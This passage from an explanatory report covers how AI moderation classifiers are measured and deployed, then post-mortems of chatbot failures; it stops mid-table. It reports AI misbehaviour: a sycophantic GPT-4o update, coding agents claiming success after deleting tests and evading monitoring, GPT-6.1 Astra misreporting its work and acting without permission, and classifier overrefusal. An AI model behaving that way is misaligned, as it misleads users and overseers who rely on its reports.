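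Many developers begin with the moderation model that OpenAI offers free of charge. It accepts text and images, and it returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, a score for each category and, where relevant, whether text or an image triggered it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), published in June 2026, includes these test results for text:

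| Category | What it covers | Also checks images | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promotion of sexual services | Yes | 0.950 |
| Violence | Death, violence or injury | Yes | 0.875 |
| Sexual/minors | Sexual content involving anyone under 18 | No | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | Promotion or depiction of self-harm | Yes | 0.841 |
| Harassment | Harassing language towards anyone | No | 0.832 |
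| Self-harm/intent | A speaker's own self-harm or plans for it | Yes | 0.826 |
| Violence/graphic | Violence in graphic detail | Yes | 0.822 |
| Hate | Hate based on a protected characteristic | No | 0.790 |
| Illicit | Advice on committing illicit acts | No | 0.747 |
| Illicit/violent | The same, with violence or getting a weapon | No | 0.725 |
| Hate/threatening | Hate with violence or serious harm | No | 0.711 |
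| Self-harm/instructions | Encouragement or instructions | Yes | 0.673 |
| Harassment/threatening | Harassment with violence or serious harm | No | 0.637 |

The area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance across all thresholds. Suppose a classifier ranks ten messages by score, and the three real threats come first, third and sixth. If Brackwell lowers the threshold just enough to catch one threat, precision is 1/1. To catch two, it must flag three messages, so precision is 2/3. To catch all three, it must flag six, so precision is 3/6. The average of these figures, about 0.72, is a common estimate of the area. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the base rate, here 0.3.

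The result therefore depends on how common violations are. If there were ten times as many harmless messages with the same spread of scores, the three precision figures would be 1, 2/12 and 3/33, and the average would fall to 0.42 even though the classifier had not changed. Some scores in OpenAI's table may be low only because the category is rare in the test data. The 0.637 for threatening harassment doesn't mean that 63.7% of flags are correct.

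That category would cover most threats against Brackwell's drivers, so the low score is a reason to test the model carefully before relying on it. The published figures cannot replace such a test, because they don't include the recall or false-positive rate at the threshold the model uses. They are also old, since OpenAI ran the evaluations for the release on 26 September 2024 and the document published 20 months later includes no newer test data or models.

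The training loop is similar to the one from 2022. OpenAI combines live data, with identifying details removed, with active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples. Some of the synthetic examples address a bias against particular groups. Filling the template "[subject] is selfish" with an ethnic group produces a hateful example, while filling it with "black blanket" produces a harmless one. Adding 69,000 such examples to the training data for an earlier version raised its score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

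### How open models score

Most comparisons of open moderation models use the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R at a single threshold:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high. A model with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 64%. The usual test sets include ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, and Aegis, a collection of safety examples from Nvidia.

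Wang and Li followed the test design of the Qwen3Guard developers and compared models on the same public sets of requests and answers. Their results include two settings of Qwen3Guard, which can label content as safe, unsafe or controversial. The strict setting treats controversial content as unsafe, and the loose setting treats it as safe:

| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 test set | Aegis | Average of six English sets |
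|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 83.9 |
| Loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 84.3 |

The two settings differ by 12 to 15 points on each of these test sets, but their averages differ by less than half a point. Each score therefore depends heavily on how well the classifier's policy matches that of the people who labelled the test. Brackwell would learn more from the one test set whose rules resemble its own than from an average.

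*OpenGuardrails* had the highest average score for English requests, 87.1. For answers, it scored 95.4 on the SafeRLHF set, where no other model exceeded 70.5. Wang and Li do not show that their training data was separate from the test data, so overlap could explain this large lead.

Qwen3Guard scores near the top in newer comparisons. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored highest in *Exstill* (2026), with 89.9 on English requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists average scores for answers of 83.6 for Qwen3Guard and 80.9 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Qwen3Guard's streaming versions, which can check an answer as the chatbot writes it, scored about three points lower than the versions that wait for the complete answer.

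An average score can hide categories that a model detects poorly. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested models on 100 harmful exchanges per category. Qwen3Guard detected 85% of hate speech, gpt-oss-safeguard 71% and Llama Guard 4 42%. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the figures were 100%, 97% and 77% respectively.

An ordinary test set labels each answer only as a whole, so it cannot show whether a streaming check flags harm at the right moment. The SingProbe team built SingStreamBench to test this. A language model labelled each answer sentence by sentence until it found the first unsafe sentence, and people verified a core set of 210 examples. Some examples pair a harmful request with a safe refusal, and others have a long harmless passage before the harmful part. A good check should flag nothing during the refusal or the harmless passage, and should flag the harm soon after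 it begins.

SingProbe separated harmful from harmless tokens better than Qwen3Guard's streaming versions on this test. On FineHarm, a similar test built by another group, the larger SingProbe model and the best Qwen3Guard version both scored 0.955. SingProbe's lead appears only on its developers' own test, so it is weaker evidence than a lead on both tests would be, although the Ant Group team considers FineHarm's labels unreliable.

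SingProbe also flagged only 0.01% of answers to five sets of harmless questions. Most covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and school science, so this was an easy test for false alarms.

### Harmless requests that look harmful, and other languages

Dedicated moderation models are usually less likely than general-purpose models to flag text that is alarming but harmless. Hu tested both kinds on the same items from public test sets, about half of them harmful. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless items on average, and all four dedicated models flagged a smaller share. One general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it had been for the writer to come out to their parents.

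The dedicated models often missed more harm in return. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

False alarms can be far more common outside English. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless English requests, but 16% in its group of mostly European languages, 23% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 63% in Southeast Asian languages and 69% in South Asian ones. The English and multilingual figures come from different test sets, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. In an early version, all the translated training examples were harmful, and the model flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Its developers then added harmless translations in every language, which reduced the problem but did not solve it.

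Other models lose much less. In *Exstill*, Qwen3Guard's score fell from 89.9 in English to 88.3 in five other languages, while the weakest model in that comparison fell from 75.8 to 56.3.

Rules also differ between countries. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, turned 17 legal and regulatory documents into test requests in 13 language settings, without translating from English. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same subject:

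| Model | Recall, simple requests | Recall, more complex requests | False-positive rate, simple requests | Average F1 on older multilingual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's free moderation model | 1% | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 44% | 4% | 6% | 69 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 94% | 72% | 27% | 71 |

The first two models do reasonably well on older tests, so language alone cannot explain why they fail almost completely here. Many of the new rules fall outside the models' fixed categories. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each request, which shows the advantage of a model that takes the policy as input. In a live application, nobody knows in advance which rule a message might break, so the application would have to supply many rules at once, as in OpenAI's harder test. Even with the right rule, gpt-oss-safeguard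 wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the simple harmless requests.

### Why a good test score may not carry over to live use

Test labels are often disputed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that when several language models relabelled examples from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. A gap of one or two points between two classifiers on such data may come from the labels.

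The HaloGuard 1.0 developers reviewed 1,420 of their model's apparent errors and concluded that the test label was wrong in 51.5% of cases. One request they disputed had been labelled harmful for saying "Write a plan for world domination". Correcting these labels would reduce the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Nearly all of the model's false alarms remained errors after the review. The developers judged the labels by their own policy, so some of the labels they counted as wrong reflect a different policy rather than a mistake.

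Removing disputed items from a test can also make a model look better than it will be in use, because reviewers of live conversations cannot skip the difficult ones. SingStreamBench started only from examples that three language models had all accepted, and *BabelSafe* kept an item only if at least four of five agreed on its label. Ruiz and Agustoslu (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, found that larger models tend to do best where human annotators agree, but often do worse than medium-sized ones where annotators disagree.

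Synthetic examples also tend to be clearer than real conversations. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to turn a list of warning signs into a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. They tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts, partly because the agency could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect users' data. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

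The overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the actual false-positive rate could still be almost 4%. In live use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A later step that summarised several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

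Public test data may differ considerably from an application's own traffic. Markov and colleagues found that live prompts were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets. A classifier trained only on public data scored 0.063 for self-harm on live traffic, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding curated synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and also adding 60,000 labelled live examples raised it to 0.621. Old test sets also lack newer slang, new kinds of misuse and the long conversations people now have with chatbots.

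The best choice of model depends on the base rate, as it did with the detectors of AI-generated images, and also on how costly each kind of error is. Hu combines the two in an expected cost:

cost = (1 − π)F + πλM

Here π is the base rate, F the false-positive rate, M the share of harmful items missed, and λ the cost of a miss compared with a false alarm. Two of the models in the study make opposite kinds of error. OLMo 2 wrongly flags 9.8% of harmless items and misses 54.1% of harmful ones, while the larger Qwen2.5 model wrongly flags 18.6% and misses 8.7%. Their costs are:

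| Base rate | Cost of a miss | OLMo 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | Same as a false alarm | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 100 times a false alarm | 0.64 | 0.27 |

When harmful content is rare and a missed case is as bad as a false alarm, the model that misses more than half of the harmful content is the better choice. Few companies would accept that miss rate for threats of violence, so Brackwell has to decide how many false alarms it would tolerate to catch one more threat. It can then compare classifiers on labelled samples of its own conversations, using the base rate it expects in live use.

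## What measurements on live traffic show

Brackwell can count a classifier's mistakes on a labelled test, but nobody has labelled live messages in advance. A flag in live use can also affect a real customer.

### What happens after a flag

| Action | What happens | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The application withholds the message or the answer | The customer gets no help |
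| Warn | The user sees a notice, often with a link to support | The user may feel accused |
| Steer | Extra instructions limit the answer or add advice, such as a helpline number | The answer is less useful, perhaps without the user knowing why |
| Switch model | A less capable or more cautious model answers | The answer may be worse |
| Queue for review | A person reads the conversation later | A stranger reads a harmless chat |
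| Suspend | The company pauses or closes the account | The user loses access |
| Report | The company informs an outside authority | An innocent person may face an investigation |

Companies combine these actions. OpenAI checks finished pictures from its image generator and blocks any that break the rules before the user sees them. In November 2026, the company announced warnings for ChatGPT users who look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning explains the consequences and lists sources of help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

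A provider can also suspend a deployer's account. If one of Brackwell's customers misuses the assistant, the provider may see only that the requests came from Brackwell. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* describes identifiers that developers can send for each end user. With these identifiers, OpenAI can trace abuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt the whole account.

When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, it blocks the request and a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic expected many false alarms at launch and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It sets the boundary so that the classifiers also catch some harmless and low-risk requests, and calls this zone the safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a reviewer triggered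 this switch by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" By the time the review appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

In Anthropic's early data, the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* points out that this average means little to people whose ordinary work triggers the switch. The effect can be very uneven. In independent tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

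Refusal rates also depend on whether they count queries or sessions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two-stage weapons classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries. If a session had 100 queries and refusals fell at random, that rate would interrupt nearly 5% of sessions.

At first, Anthropic also steered some answers without telling users. Willison (2026) quoted its description of measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" when users asked for help with building advanced language models. The next day, Willison reported that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and said it would make the measures visible. Hidden steering also makes user feedback misleading, because someone who presses thumbs-down on a deliberately weakened answer is rating the restriction, and a deployer reading the trace cannot tell.

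### Uber's trial without blocking

Some filters keep an application on topic as well as safe. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. A language model reads an agent's code and drafts a list of what the agent is for, which staff use as a starting point. A second language model then compares every request and every answer with the list and blocks what doesn't fit. The customer has to wait for both checks, so Uber wanted each to take less than 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by outside providers could not do this consistently. The model Uber chose runs on the company's own servers and typically takes 95 milliseconds.

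Before the filter blocks anything, it runs in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. Uber uses this period to find legitimate requests that the list left out. Brackwell could use shadow mode to count how many ordinary customers a new filter would have turned away, but it would not learn how customers react to a block.

Uber compared how well several models screened requests to one of its agents, including three sets of harmless requests that represented its real traffic. The model Uber chose approved 99% to 100% of the harmless requests, but also 5% of off-topic requests and 15% of attacks. The smallest model approved 11% of the attacks but would have blocked about half of customers' most common requests.

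The researchers also built a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four invented agents, such as a banking assistant. With only a general description of the agent, the filter approved 25% of the messages it should have blocked. With the list, revised once after a review of the filter's mistakes, it approved 4.7%. It wrongly blocked just under 4% of harmless messages either way. Adding a second list, of forbidden requests, raised that figure to 8.2%. The benchmark's labels come from the same list that the filter uses, so these results measure how well the model follows the list, not whether the list is right.

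Pal and colleagues describe the filter's error rates in live use as "very low", but in a busy service even small differences in the rate affect many customers. If Brackwell's assistant wrongly blocked 1% of its 10,000 daily conversations, it would turn away 100 customers a day. At the benchmark's rate, it would turn away more than 350.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Most live checks pass the conversation to a separate classifier. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude judge each conversation itself, a method that *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls self-assessment. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it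 and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

Self-assessment takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it processes in a key-value cache, and these are still in memory just after a reply. Suppose the conversation has 20,000 tokens, the added instruction has 50 and the assessment has 60. A separate classifier would have to process all 20,000 tokens, while self-assessment adds only 110. Writing a token takes longer than reading one, so the time saved is proportionally smaller than the reduction in tokens, but it is still large for a long conversation. Anthropic also gets the judgement of its main model, which would be expensive to run as a separate check on every conversation.

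Zhang and colleagues compared Fable 5's self-assessments with assessments by a stronger model instructed to look for misuse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger model flagged, and 94% of those that the stronger model marked as high priority.

These figures measure agreement between two models, because nobody knows which conversations were actually harmful. Suppose 1,000 conversations were harmful and the stronger classifier found 800 of them with no false alarms. Self-assessment would have flagged 624 of those 800. It might also have flagged anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its real recall could be between 62% and 82%. Any of those 200 that it flagged would count as false alarms in the comparison, even though they were harmful. If the stronger classifier also made false alarms, the uncertainty would be greater.

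With one harmful conversation in a thousand, only about 7% of flags would be correct by the precision formula, even if the published figures held for real harm. The priority score is therefore important because it lets reviewers start with the most serious cases and leave the rest to other checks.

A more basic objection is that the model judges its own work. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that a prompt that gets Claude to cooperate may also distort its later verdict. A small separate classifier is less capable, but it has not already been influenced by the attacker's prompt. There is some evidence that a model's account of its own behaviour can mislead a checker. In an Anthropic investigation discussed in *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), an AI monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's explanations, and about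 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

Zhang and colleagues call the assessment preliminary and use it alongside other classifiers. They report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve the other classifiers. This should reassure anyone who fears that self-assessment will replace independent checks, but it is less reassuring about conversations in which an attacker has already fooled the model. When Claude refuses a request, it has usually recognised the problem, so flagging the conversation afterwards is easy. Recall among harmful conversations in which Claude complied would be a more useful figure. Claude records whether it refused, so Anthropic could calculate this if people judged a sample of conversations chosen independently of the assessments.

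### OpenAI's image classifier

Reviewers can settle more cases when the content is an image and the law defines what is prohibited. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier, free to vetted organisations, for abuse images that are not yet on any list of known files. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with it, a document that describes a model's data, tests and limits. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that other makers of such classifiers have not published model cards.

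OpenAI's online evaluation used images that people had uploaded to its services. The company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, of which about 200 were abusive, and precision would rise from 20% to about 38%. Reviewers would see far fewer harmless images. However, comparing the two tools cannot reveal abusive images that both miss.

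Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result from each:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one type of material |

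The three percentages measure different things, so 90% is not a better result than 72%. The invideo AI figure also depends on that company's own rules for banning people.

An overall figure can hide poor performance on one group. On a test set, the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could go undetected more often if the test set resembles real cases. They add that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better or worse, since their makers don't publish such results.

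OpenAI does not intend the classifier to replace human judgement. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation gets access only if it can review flagged material and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

### Bans, appeals and reports

Companies also publish counts of what they did after a flag. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these for accounts it banned between January and June 2026, and Anthropic published the same counts for the half-year before. The last three rows follow from the first three:

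| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Bans overturned per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's figures of 3.3% for 2025 and 10.6% for 2026 come only from users who appealed their bans, so they can't be read as the classifiers' error rates. Only about one banned user in 28 appealed, and those users were not a random sample. Someone who has lost months of work has much more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of throwaway accounts, though some wrongly banned people probably just move to another chatbot.

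The published counts are consistent with many different rates of wrongful bans in 2026. The rate is 0.4% if every overturned ban was a mistake and everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban. It is 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts, if users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did.

Calculating the classifier's false-positive rate would require knowing how many harmless accounts Anthropic checked, so even the true share of wrong bans would not give that rate. Some bans are unrelated to harmful content, since Anthropic also closes accounts in countries it does not serve. Other checks may come between the flag and the ban, and the staff who decide appeals can make mistakes. Some appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year.

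Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, perhaps through one faulty rule that it later corrected. It may also have become more generous or more careful in deciding appeals, which would be an improvement. It could find out by having reviewers re-judge a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child abuse material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. Matching against known files produced 84% of them, and a classifier for new images produced 13%. Matching is much better at finding known files than a classifier is at finding new images, so the lower share doesn't mean that new images are rare.

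For the previous half-year, Anthropic published a count of "pieces of content" (5,005) instead of reports, so we can't conclude from the two numbers that the problem tripled. OpenAI explains about its own figures that one report can include several images, and that a company may send more than one report about the same user or image.

### Finding patterns without reading individual chats

Flag counts cover only what a company already looks for. To find out what else people do with Claude, Anthropic uses a system it first described in 2024 as Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the system works.

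Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as "what task is the user working on?" Software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Staff who use it for research see the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

Brackwell could use such a system to notice that 300 customers had asked about the same missing screw, without anyone reading every chat. It can also reveal coordinated misuse. In 2024 Anthropic described a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did.

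In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system to study their own questions, each with data from about 250,000 conversations from April and May. It then gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. A small number can sometimes be worked out from the others. For example, if 70% of a group of 100 conversations are rated "low" in frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining one must be "high".

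The descriptions can also mislead. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, however minor. The system's instructions also encourage clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a group's description can sound worse than the conversations in it. Anthropic removed the answers to one question from the Oxford group's results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. It advises researchers to offer "nothing notable" as an answer, or to group only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

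Outsiders can avoid these limits when users share their full conversations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from a public collection and from work at the research organisation Transluce. In about 2% of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by saying it had converted all the tests when it had deleted one. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. Readers can check the full transcripts, but programmers who publish their sessions may not be typical, so the 2% is a rough guide at best.

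### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI has used similar automated analysis to estimate how many ChatGPT users may be in serious difficulty. It published these figures in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
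| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of messages also includes those with less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The three groups may overlap, so their totals can't be added. The figures don't count diagnoses or show that ChatGPT caused the problem. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at night.

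OpenAI warned that small changes in method can greatly change the measured rate of such rare events. Suppose its software recognised 80% of users with signs of suicidal planning. If it flagged no one else, a measured share of 0.15% would mean a true share of about 0.19%. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, the true share would be about 0.06%. Either way, hundreds of thousands of people would be affected each week, so the case for looking after them does not depend on the exact figure.

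The company also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory answers in these three areas by 65% to 80% in live use. This estimate is harder to interpret because clinicians judging whether answers were acceptable agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI has since replaced the model several times, so the 2025 figures do not measure how ChatGPT handles such conversations now.

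### Who may read a flagged chat

The Imperial College test covered only the results that Anthropic gives to researchers, not when staff may open an individual conversation. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy guidance barred employees from reading chats by default, with exceptions for chats that users had submitted as feedback and for designated safety staff enforcing its rules. OpenAI said in August 2025 that conversations in which a user planned to harm others would go to a small, trained team, which could close accounts and in some cases contact the police.

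A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that conversations with AI deserve similar protection to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He said the company was developing ways to keep users' data private even from its own employees, with an exception for the most serious risks, including threats to someone's life and plans to harm others.

One reason for human review is that the classifiers are unreliable. A company that closed accounts or contacted the authorities based only on an automated flag would often punish innocent people, and someone has to look at the evidence when a user appeals. Another is that misuse can be serious. Zhang and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which attackers used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations.

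The same weakness is an argument against review. In the invented example of threats to Brackwell's drivers, reviewers who relied on the first classifier would read 11 innocent people's chats for every real threat. Those chats might mention an illness or a divorce. People who know a stranger may read their chats might stop asking for help, including those the review is meant to protect. Users also cannot easily check a promise that only a few trained employees have access.

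Better classifiers would ease the conflict. Brackwell's second automated check would keep most of those harmless chats away from reviewers, but it would also miss a few more threats. A company can show warnings and helpline numbers without anyone reading the chat, so it can reserve human review for cases that might lead to a ban or a report.

Another approach is to change where the data is stored. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their conversations, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, in public testing since November 2026, that looks for such patterns while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This gives the business more control over its data, but an employee who has asked Claude about a grievance at work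 might prefer to have the conversation read by someone at Anthropic than by someone at her own company.

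## Post-mortems of declines in quality and behaviour

Moderation checks are little help when an application gets worse in a way nobody expected, so its makers have to trace the cause from complaints. Sometimes they publish a post-mortem, which explains what failed, why the usual checks missed it and what they will change. OpenAI and Anthropic have published post-mortems on three episodes between April 2025 and April 2026.

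### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that drew on users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

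*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The invented example of the kettle's wiring has the same trade-off. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report a test that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

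The update had generally done well in OpenAI's usual offline tests, which run a fixed set of prompts before release. Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but mostly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

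In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version, based on their votes, choices between two answers and patterns of use. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to win votes, so, as with Meta's hearts, the result was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

The only warning came from expert testers who tried the model before launch. Some said that it "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it went ahead with the launch.

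OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault in its ordinary conversation was hard to overlook.

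User feedback contributed to the problem and then helped expose it. Users can describe in a complaint how the chatbot has changed, whereas a vote records whether they liked one answer.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

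### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Nearly 17 months later, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published on 28 September, reported that the model had been due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) took the quotation in its title from the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

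Deception and reliability were on the 2025 list, so in this case OpenAI did what it had promised. The decision also had a downside, because GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. In September 2026 it described an evaluation that can stop a model before staff use it. The evaluation tests alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. That summer OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models that staff use, and further protections once a model reaches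 the public.

The harder part of the promise was to block a launch on testers' impressions alone. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra did not test this, because the model's poor results on alignment tests matched the researchers' concerns. Its faults also concerned how an agent carries out tasks, which is a different problem from flattery in conversation.

Outside pressure may also have played a part. Zeff writes that the decision followed a summer of reports about misbehaving AI systems, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links it to a push within the industry to slow down. The cancelled launch shows that OpenAI is willing to stop a model because of its behaviour, but nobody has published figures on how many models with similar problems it released in the meantime.

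### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic began investigating in late August and found three faults, all in the systems that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual technical detail.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

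On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining fault was harder to find. Claude chooses each token at random from a short list of the most probable ones, and the software drew up this list with an approximate method to save time. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. The fault appeared or disappeared with irrelevant details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same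 prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic says that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. A calculation with invented complaint rates shows why. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of answers from the wrong server:

| Share of requests sent to the wrong server | Complaints per 10,000 answers | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
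| 0.8% | 103 | 3% |
| 16% | 164 | 64% |

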